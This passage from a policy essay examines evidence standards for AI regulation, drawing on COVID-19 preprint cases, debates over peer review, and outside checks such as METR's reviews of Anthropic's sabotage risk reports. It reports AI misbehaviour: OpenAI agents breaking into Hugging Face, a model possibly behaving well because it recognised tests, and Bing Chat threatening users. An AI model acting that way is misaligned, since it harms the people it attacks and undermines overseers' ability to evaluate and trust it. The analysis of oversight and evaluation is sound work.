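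The letter overstates the opposite case. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises it as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Yet METR had published its time-horizon series two months before the speech. The series doesn't measure reasoning in general, but it was data on how fast AI was improving. By autumn 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. "Approaching human reasoning" now looks like a fair description of 2026, and the signatories' confidence looks misplaced. They were right that the Commission had poor grounds for the claim when von der Leyen made it. But the letter also relied on reputation, since it opened by describing its signatories as experts and gained force as more of them signed.

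Shrishak and Birhane worry that such claims lead to spending. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to a €7 million project to give the Commission its own AI tool. The plan's wording is better evidence of influence than the speech, because AI was only one of several examples in the speech and the case for a flexible budget didn't depend on it. Von der Leyen believed in fast progress but was not simply an ally of the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that in September 2026 she backed a slowdown in AI development and said the EU would bring the AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace it.

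## What did governing on preprints during COVID-19 show?

During COVID-19, governments made far larger decisions based on unreviewed research than any they have yet made about AI. Researchers later counted how often official documents cited preprints and how often the preprints' findings changed. Three papers from the spring of 2020 show what those counts leave out. Only one of them had passed peer review, and it turned out to be the worst of the three.

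### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, a group at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published its ninth report on the virus, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The group adapted a simulation designed for influenza planning. Each simulated person lives in a household, may go to school or work, and can infect the people they meet. The group assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

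If nobody imposed restrictions or changed their behaviour, which the team thought unlikely, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough calculation comes close to the British figure, since 81% of 65 million people, with a fatality rate of 0.9%, gives about 470,000 deaths. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart would halve the deaths, but patients would still overwhelm critical care. The team therefore preferred suppression, which meant distancing the whole population, perhaps with breaks, until a vaccine arrived.

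The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, met the same day. That afternoon the prime minister told people to avoid non-essential contact, and a compulsory lockdown followed a week later. INGSA's *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential contact* (2020) names the Imperial modelling as a key input to SAGE, but the Imperial paper was one of four behind that day's consensus statement by the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O. The SAGE minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), attribute the change in advice to "accumulating data", including data on critical-care capacity. Report 9 clearly influenced the decision, but it probably wasn't enough on its own to cause the change.

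The report quickly drew some outside criticism. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*, Ian Hall of the University of Nottingham pointed out that nobody knew how many people were infected, so the severity figures rested partly on assumptions. Imperial released a cleaned-up version of its code later that spring. A Cambridge researcher ran it and got results close to the originals, which confirmed the calculation but not the assumptions.

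Officials' most damaging error was to underestimate how fast the epidemic was growing. The prime minister said on 16 March that cases could double every five or six days. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the true figure at 3.7 to 4.2 days. Over three weeks, cases grow 38-fold if they double every four days, compared with 14-fold if they double every five and a half.

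The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) called the response "too little, too late". According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. A critic in UnHerd (2025) called this estimate "simply not credible" and cited a review in which lockdowns cut COVID deaths by just over 3% on average. Five years of further research haven't settled the disagreement, because nobody can observe an England that locked down a week earlier.

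### The Santa Clara antibody study

A month after Report 9, Stanford researchers posted a preprint suggesting that the virus was much less deadly. They had tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, and found antibodies in 50. After adjusting for the county's population and for errors in the test, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, less than a quarter of Imperial's figure. A co-author publicised the result in *The Wall Street Journal*, and opponents of lockdowns cited it as evidence that the restrictions were excessive.

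Within days, statisticians found that false positives could explain every positive result in the study. The test had wrongly given a positive result for two of 401 samples known to be free of the virus. With so few samples, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.7%. At that rate, 3,330 people who had never been infected would produce about 57 positive results, more than the study found. The researchers had also recruited through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people who had been ill and wanted a test.

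A revision two weeks later added far more data on false positives and widened the range to 1.3% to 4.7%. A journal published a later version in 2021 with a central estimate of 2.8%, so peer review didn't overturn the infection estimate. The low fatality rate, however, was hard to reconcile with data from New York City. By early May, COVID-19 had killed about 0.2% of the city's entire population, while antibody surveys suggested that only about a fifth of residents had caught it. Fatality rates vary with age and with the strain on hospitals, but a rate of 0.2% would have meant that almost everyone in the city had already been infected.

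Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) note in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* that medRxiv, the server hosting the Santa Clara preprint, had displayed a banner since mid-March asking journalists not to report preprints as established fact. The preprint still appeared in 434 news articles and drew 26,763 tweets, more than any other COVID preprint in their study. It also attracted 582 comments on the server, almost four times as many as the next most-commented preprint, so the publicity brought scrutiny as well as misuse.

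### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of about 96,000 COVID patients in 671 hospitals. The study reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, died more often than those who didn't. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder co-wrote the study. Three days later, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial. Some other trials stopped too.

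Outside researchers soon noticed that the paper reported more deaths in its Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. More than 100 of them signed an open letter listing this and other problems. Surgisphere refused to give its full data to independent auditors, and on 4 June the other three authors retracted the paper. The WHO had announced the day before that its trial would resume.

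*The Lancet*'s reviewers had assessed the analysis without seeing the records behind it. The journal later published a statement called "Learning from a retraction" and changed how it reviews large real-world datasets, according to Watson (2022). It now requires more than one author to have accessed and verified the data.

The RECOVERY trial, a large British experiment that assigned treatments at random, announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. No journal had yet reviewed the result. Eleven days later it announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and British hospitals adopted the drug that day. Statisticians had first spent a weekend triple-checking the finding, and Peter Horby, one of the trial's leaders, told Watson that "we had to try and break" it. The preprint followed on 22 June and the journal article in July. Waiting for the article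 would have led to more deaths, whereas the checking caused little delay.

### How often officials cited preprints, and how often the findings changed

The preprint *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 7,730 COVID documents that governments, think tanks and international bodies had published by late May 2020. Of the research papers these documents cited, 19.9% had appeared that same year, more than ten times the rate in other policy documents. But the documents drew mainly on peer-reviewed journals and cited papers on preprint servers less often than average. The version published in *Science* in 2021 left out one of the preprint's most striking findings, that countries whose officials wrote more about COVID early in the pandemic went on to have fewer deaths.

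Fraser and colleagues looked at 81 COVID documents from the WHO, the EU's disease agency and the British Parliament's science office. Fifty-two cited at least one preprint, and in those, preprints usually made up less than 20% of the references. That share is well below the two in five that Tran and colleagues found for AI, though their figure covers only the research articles in public comments.

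*Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* (van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues, 2024) found that British government meetings had considered or received 128 of the team's reports, two of its preprints and none of its 231 journal articles. The reports and preprints that later appeared in journals took 202 days on average to do so. Imperial researchers wrote the study. However, *COVID-19 education policy often relied on older research despite available new evidence* (Mahfouz, Capra and Mulgan, 2026) found that policy documents on schooling often cited studies from before the pandemic when similar newer ones existed.

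Several teams have compared preprints with their later journal versions. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) read 184 pairs of abstracts for *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers trials posted in 2021. *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints in COVID-19 Policy*, by Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues, starts from 600 preprints that two US federal agencies had cited in regular COVID guidance.

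| Study | Preprints compared with journal versions | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184, published by April 2020 | A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of COVID abstracts and 7.2% of others |
| *Comparison of Preprint Postings* | 119 randomised trials | 65 differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions; the main conclusion changed in 2 |
| Evans and colleagues | 464 cited in US guidance, all with some change in wording | 105 changed in ways that could affect policy; 44 of those affected the guidance |

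Only one abstract in the Brierley sample contradicted its preprint version. But just 4% of COVID preprints had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, and those may well have been the soundest. None of these studies can show how many of the preprints that never reached a journal were wrong. Reviewers were also not necessarily responsible for the changes between versions, since authors collect more data and change their minds.

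Most worryingly, Evans and colleagues found that the agencies updated their guidance for only nine of the papers with policy-relevant changes. Most of the preprints had been good enough to cite, but the agencies were wrong not to check them again later.

### The safeguards

A group of publishers formed the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative and recruited researchers who promised to referee papers quickly. RoRI (2022) studied the initiative and also made recommendations on reviewing preprints. Fraser and colleagues cite an analysis finding that 14 medical journals cut the time from submission to acceptance by an average of 45 days. In their own study, COVID preprints were published in a journal after a median of 68 days, compared with 116 for other preprints. Some services reviewed preprints directly, but researchers made limited use of them.

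Warning labels took less effort but were a weaker safeguard. Preprint servers displayed banners, and the British government put a clear notice on its page for Report 9 (2020) stating that the paper had not been peer reviewed and was not a forecast. The government published that page on 12 June, almost three months after acting on the report.

Living reviews dealt better with the problem of outdated evidence. Researchers who run a living review keep searching for new trials and recalculate the overall result as they find them. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) used one such review, COVID-NMA, to track how results changed between versions of the same study. *Comparing Numerical Results Between Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Publications of COVID-19 Trials* (Davidson, Chaimani and Boutron) compared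 the numbers to help decide whether living reviews should include preprints. An official who cites a living review doesn't have to notice each correction personally.

Britain also relied on expert groups. SPI-M-O compared results from several independent modelling teams before SAGE advised ministers. This protected ministers from a mistake by any one team, but it took time. Ferguson complained in his witness statement that Imperial had published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O didn't report one in its consensus until after 1 March. The delay was real, although Ferguson was defending his own group's work.

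Agreement among experts didn't prevent shared errors either. According to the BBC, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could precisely control the first wave. The Inquiry has since recommended, in *Core UK decision-making and political governance*, that governments keep a register of experts and promptly publish technical advice and advisory groups' minutes.

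### How far the comparison with AI holds

Suh and colleagues (2025) treat the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT as two shocks that may have pushed researchers towards preprints. They warn that errors in unreviewed papers could do serious damage in AI governance, as in public health. But they didn't test whether officials dealing with AI face the same problems as officials dealing with a virus.

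The comparison with AI largely holds on speed, because new models outpace the journals as the epidemic did. Uncertainty may be even greater for AI. The top of Imperial's range for the fatality rate was three and a half times the bottom, while the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 times the bottom.

Frontier AI developers' claims are harder for outsiders to check than COVID-19 research was. Santa Clara's critics needed only the published test counts and some arithmetic, and anyone could run Imperial's code once it was public, but frontier developers keep their internal models and logs private. Surgisphere is a closer parallel because a company held the records there too, but outsiders caught that error because Australia kept its own count of deaths. AI has few independent records of this kind, although Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility.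 The difference in how easily outsiders can check the work is also smaller for research on how models learn, such as Betley and colleagues' misalignment paper.

Claims about COVID-19 could also be checked quickly. Within weeks, New York's deaths made the lowest fatality estimates untenable. A forecast of a rare AI catastrophe can't be checked that quickly. If the chance were 1% a year, a decade without a catastrophe would still be about 90% likely, so it would barely help distinguish a forecast of 1% from a forecast of zero. Claims about what models can do are easier to check, and several experiments have already tested Amodei's 2023 warning about biology.

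Even in the pandemic, outcomes tested only some of the claims. Britain imposed restrictions, so nobody found out whether 510,000 people would have died without them. More than a million Americans died despite restrictions and vaccines, which makes Imperial's projection of 2.2 million deaths believable but doesn't confirm it. A government that prevents an AI disaster will have the same difficulty proving that it was right to act.

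## Is a demand for peer-reviewed proof a sound reason not to regulate?

In 2020, governments couldn't wait for journals to review research on Covid-19 because the virus was already killing people. Frontier AI has caused no comparable disaster, so legislators might seem to have time to wait for better research. Investors, academics and politicians have made various arguments for waiting since 2024. Most of them asked for "evidence", and very few asked for peer review. Asking for evidence is easier to defend, but it leaves open what would count.

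### Who asks for what

In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom opposing SB 1047. They told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Newsom made a similar demand for evidence when he vetoed the bill the next month.

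The same year, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a proposal by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Fortune (2024) names Fei-Fei Li among those who signed on. In December, the venture capitalist Martin Casado went further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), arguing that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk over existing computer systems.

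Later statements were looser. In June 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that companies should do safety work in the open and not "in a dark room" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, the free-market group FEE published a commentary objecting to calls for urgent action on AI and jobs "in the absence of convincing evidence".

The explicit demands for peer review had purposes other than delaying regulation. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST, which planned to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another and didn't revise their findings in response to experts' criticism. RAND, whose report on AI and biosecurity they had cited, replied that the report had been peer reviewed as part of its usual quality checks, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). But RAND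 runs that review itself, so the two sides may have meant different things by "peer review". According to CADE's summary, the scientists who asked Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her remark about human reasoning also contrasted executives' statements with peer-reviewed evidence. They were objecting to a claim of fast progress.

### The argument for waiting

The strict version of the argument, which few of these people would sign, has four steps:

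1. Costly rules need strong evidence.
2. Peer review is the mark of strong evidence.
3. Claims of catastrophic risk from frontier AI lack that mark.
4. Governments should therefore wait.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the best defence of demanding strong evidence for burdensome rules. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open models would restrict people who had done nothing wrong, so the government would owe them a convincing explanation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the bar should be higher when a rule acts on predicted harm, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer or bypasses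 the normal process of government. They cite US encryption policy as a warning. The government restricted exports of encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Waiting for proof can also do harm, and conclusive evidence may arrive only with the disaster. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine safe flights did not rule out a high risk, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine of them about 5% of the time. Engineers had warned about the seals that failed, and their data on the seals was more useful evidence than the record of safe flights.

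The case for peer review is that legislators who can't judge a method need a test that doesn't depend on who is speaking. But even Bommasani's group, writing in *Science* in July 2025, described peer review as only one proxy for "certifying" evidence, or deciding whether it is credible. Medicine has a more specific system called GRADE, which rates the evidence for a conclusion from high to very low. Guideline panels start from the type of study and lower the rating for bias, imprecise estimates, conflicting results and similar problems, but they don't raise it for publication in a journal.

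Someone also has to combine studies that disagree. The group thought the *International AI Safety Report* was well placed to do both jobs for AI. Its 96 experts look beyond peer review and choose sources for their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, so a careful preprint can qualify. These criteria leave a lot to the experts' judgement, so two panels could easily choose different sources.

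Casado had a fair point in 2024 about the lack of evidence. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He also said that nobody had found a meaningful example of deepfakes swaying that year's US presidential election. The *Science* article similarly described scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations as already doing harm, and the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as only partial.

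The claim is weaker now. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) cites the July 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI as cases of AI acting on its own, and *Nature* had by then published Betley and colleagues' misalignment paper. The R Street Institute's September op-ed, *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, compares AI warnings to the Mayan calendar's supposed 2012 prediction. That comparison doesn't fit a break-in that the victim reported, though it might fit a forecast with no mechanism behind it. Still, neither the break-ins nor the *Nature* paper shows that a catastrophe is likely. Marginal risk is also harder to measure for an AI agent that breaks into a company than in biology, where the baseline is a search engine. The baseline for the agent could be a human hacker, a computer worm or the same agent in a better container.

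Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that makes companies reveal what they know.

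### Why some evidence never appears

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI isn't representative of what there is to find. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile and threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and outsiders couldn't work it out. Other gaps exist because some problems are harder to study. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements and train it not to, but subtler prejudice in its word associations can survive the training. Scholars who work on India have also argued that a research community centred on the West will tend to overlook bias about caste and religion.

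*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. That figure shows that researchers without such ties are hard to find, but it doesn't show that the ties changed anyone's results.

These biases would mostly hide harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe others that would exaggerate it. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both accounts could be right, since the first is mainly about experiments and incident reports and the second about forecasts. An official should therefore ask whether a piece of evidence is more likely to understate harm or exaggerate it.

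### Tobacco, fossil fuels and saccharin

The most damaging charge against the wait-for-proof argument is that other industries used it in bad faith. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) says they decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Casper and colleagues present three unsigned quotations and invite readers to guess their sources, which are a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990, and the Lofgren letter.

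The quotations sound alike, but the evidence available at the time was different. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reviewed a large body of research and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes in August 2024. A call for more evidence can be reasonable at one time and an excuse ten years later, so it can't be judged by its wording alone.

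Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which waiting turned out badly, but with saccharin it turned out well. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". His experience makes his view worth considering on tobacco, but "always" is too strong given what happened with saccharin.

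Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the opposite of what tobacco companies did, by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders stress the risks, and offers the cynical explanation that frightened regulators will rely on the companies for guidance, which is close to Yann LeCun's complaint about Anthropic. The investors and companies that ask for more proof are often not the ones warning of danger.

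The comparison is strongest when it concerns what companies know and the public doesn't, which is how California's working group used it. Fossil fuel companies also had internal research that the public couldn't see. These precedents are a good argument for making AI companies disclose their findings, but they don't show that those findings will be alarming.

### Extinction probabilities

Where evidence is lacking, some supporters of strict rules cite estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but extinction from AI has no past cases to draw on. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which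 varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, while the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's good track record wouldn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. So someone who rates a one-in-a-million danger at 1% could have an excellent record for a lifetime.

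Defenders of forecasting reply that people can make useful estimates for events with little precedent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all such forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can score within a few years.

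The essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is open to the same objection, because it is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. The essay's case is stronger when it recommends policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

### What the critics agree on

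Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. Governments would set up an AI institute and make developers register frontier models. Developers would document each model's intended uses and scale, risk assessments done by themselves and by outsiders, their plans for reducing risk, and the model's effects after release. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Regulators would get the full documents and the public redacted copies, and courts could compare one company's documents with its rivals'. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt incident reports. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the goals, while the United States and Britain each met one, having set up an AI institute. California has since adopted several of the goals in SB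 53.

The paper gives a good reason to make such rules compulsory. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court can later order them to hand over the document. A company that follows this advice knows less about its own product, and so does everyone else. Compulsory documentation removes that option, but it could also backfire. A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard, so the rules need to require testing as well as reporting.

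The table compares what three groups of authors say about the main measures. Kapoor and Narayanan's views come from their 2026 essay and *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

| Measure | Casper and colleagues | Bommasani's group, 2025 | Kapoor and Narayanan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of safety practices | Require it | Require it of major companies | Support it |
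| Outside testing | Require it | Encourage it before release | Support audits |
| Incident reports | Require them | Expand them | Support a requirement |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Make companies state their policy | Create it | Support it |
| Licences or limits on release | Thin science can justify delay | A high standard of evidence (from the 2024 proposal) | Generally oppose them |

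The three groups aren't fully independent. Narayanan is a co-author of both papers by Bommasani's group, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. But Casper and colleagues also criticized the 2024 proposal, calling its milestones "unworkably vague" and pointing out that five of its authors hadn't disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The *Science* version lists authors' company roles and makes more specific recommendations, possibly because of this criticism.

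These researchers still disagree about what to do next. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable trigger until governments can test models well, while Bommasani's group warns against relying on them alone. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not attackers use AI. They think limits on releasing models would help for only a few months, until others caught up.

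### What a mistake costs

An invented example shows why one standard of evidence can't fit every rule. Suppose an official worries about a danger that, if real, would do an average of $20 billion of damage a year. Requiring developers to disclose their test results would cost them $4 million a year and prevent 5% of the damage. Requiring a licence for every new model would cost $1 billion a year in delays and paperwork and prevent half the damage.

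A rule is worth having if

chance that the danger is real × damage the rule would prevent > cost of the rule

| | Disclosure | Licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $4 million | $1 billion |
| Damage prevented each year, if the danger is real | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Worth having if the chance exceeds | 0.4% | 10% |
| Effect of waiting a year, if the chance is 2% | Loses $16 million | Saves $800 million |
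| Effect of waiting a year, if the chance is 20% | Loses $196 million | Loses $1 billion |

With the estimate at 2%, the official should adopt disclosure now and hold off on licensing. If a preprint raises the estimate to 5%, neither decision changes, so it hardly matters whether a journal has reviewed it. If the preprint would raise the estimate to 15%, it would change the decision on licensing, so the official should have other experts check it first. There would be time for that check, because at 5% a year without licensing still saves $500 million on average.

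The licensing result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that dangerous abilities spread within months anyway, a licence might prevent only 5% of the damage, and would be worth its cost only if the danger were certain. Evidence about whether a rule works therefore matters as much as evidence about the danger. If the damage were a hundred times larger, licensing would be worthwhile if the danger were more than 0.1% likely. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost anything. The disclosure result is less sensitive to these assumptions, but disclosure isn't automatically worthwhile either. If it prevented only 0.1% of the damage, the danger would have to be more than 20% likely.

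### The same standard for both sides

Supporters of regulation have often accepted weak studies. Many cited the MIT class exercise on pandemics and Amodei's unpublished biology study. Casper and colleagues also make a claim without enough support. They call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" but don't estimate the cost or mention that forced disclosure can raise free-speech problems in the United States.

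Opponents of regulation don't meet the standard of peer-reviewed proof either. Casado's article calls AI "tremendously safe" and warns that bad rules might weaken security, but it cites no study for either claim. He told a conference that same month that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and shouldn't be driving the conversation. Tran and colleagues found that university and civil society comments on federal AI proposals contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. They think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, though they didn't check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones making those calls.

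A fair test of either side is whether it will say in advance what result would change its mind. Transformer put this challenge to critics of SB 1047 in 2024, and argued that if a legislature starts work only after a model shows a dangerous ability, passing a law might take another two years. Casado doesn't say what finding would be enough, and supporters seldom say what result would lead them to drop a bill.

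The demand for peer-reviewed proof should also apply to laws that prevent regulation. The ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have been a major commitment too, and its backers had no peer-reviewed evidence that AI would stay safe for that long.

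## What checks these documents if journals do not?

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both rely on documents that have not been peer reviewed, but other people check some of them. Outside evaluators and government institutes test models, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in detail. Critics examine the reports after publication. California can now also fine large developers that mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

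### Outside and government testing

A developer that wants an outside test usually chooses the tester and the version of the model to provide. It also writes the system card, so it decides which results to include and how to present them.

Testers have more control when they publish separately. The US and UK government institutes, whose results OpenAI had left out of its o1 card, released their own report about two weeks later. METR published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but it has less reason than a developer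 to call an awkward fact unimportant.

Government institutes can publish their results without a developer, but in the United States and Britain they mostly depend on developers for early access to models. The European Commission no longer does. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to obtain access to models to evaluate them.

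Good testers are also scarce. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection delayed SB 53's audit requirement (since dropped) to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

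### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's written reviews are the closest thing to journal review. In October, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

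For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version of the report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one.

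METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. It suspected that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed.

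The survey came up again in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it.

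Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) added that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result downwards, although METR had no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

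METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An official who told legislators only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out the more useful part of the review.

Anthropic could redact or veto METR's reviews. It did neither in May. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants to remove the general veto. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

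The March review took 29 days from the start of METR's work to publication, and the May one took 63. Both were much quicker than journal review, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so neither could have affected the decision to release it.

### Investigations and public criticism

Outsiders have also begun to investigate incidents. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune covered both in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they noted.

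Readers commenting on a forum copy of the *Brief independent investigation* welcomed it but criticized its terms. One complained that the investigators could cover only 7 to 13 July, had to keep to seven questions and couldn't query the model responsible for most of the activity. The dates in this complaint look wrong, since the investigators give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. The commenter is correct about the model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

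Another reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite METR back. Others pointed out that OpenAI had originally offered two days and let the investigators return twice. OpenAI's control is a fair reason to doubt that the investigators saw everything, but not much reason to doubt what they reported seeing. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

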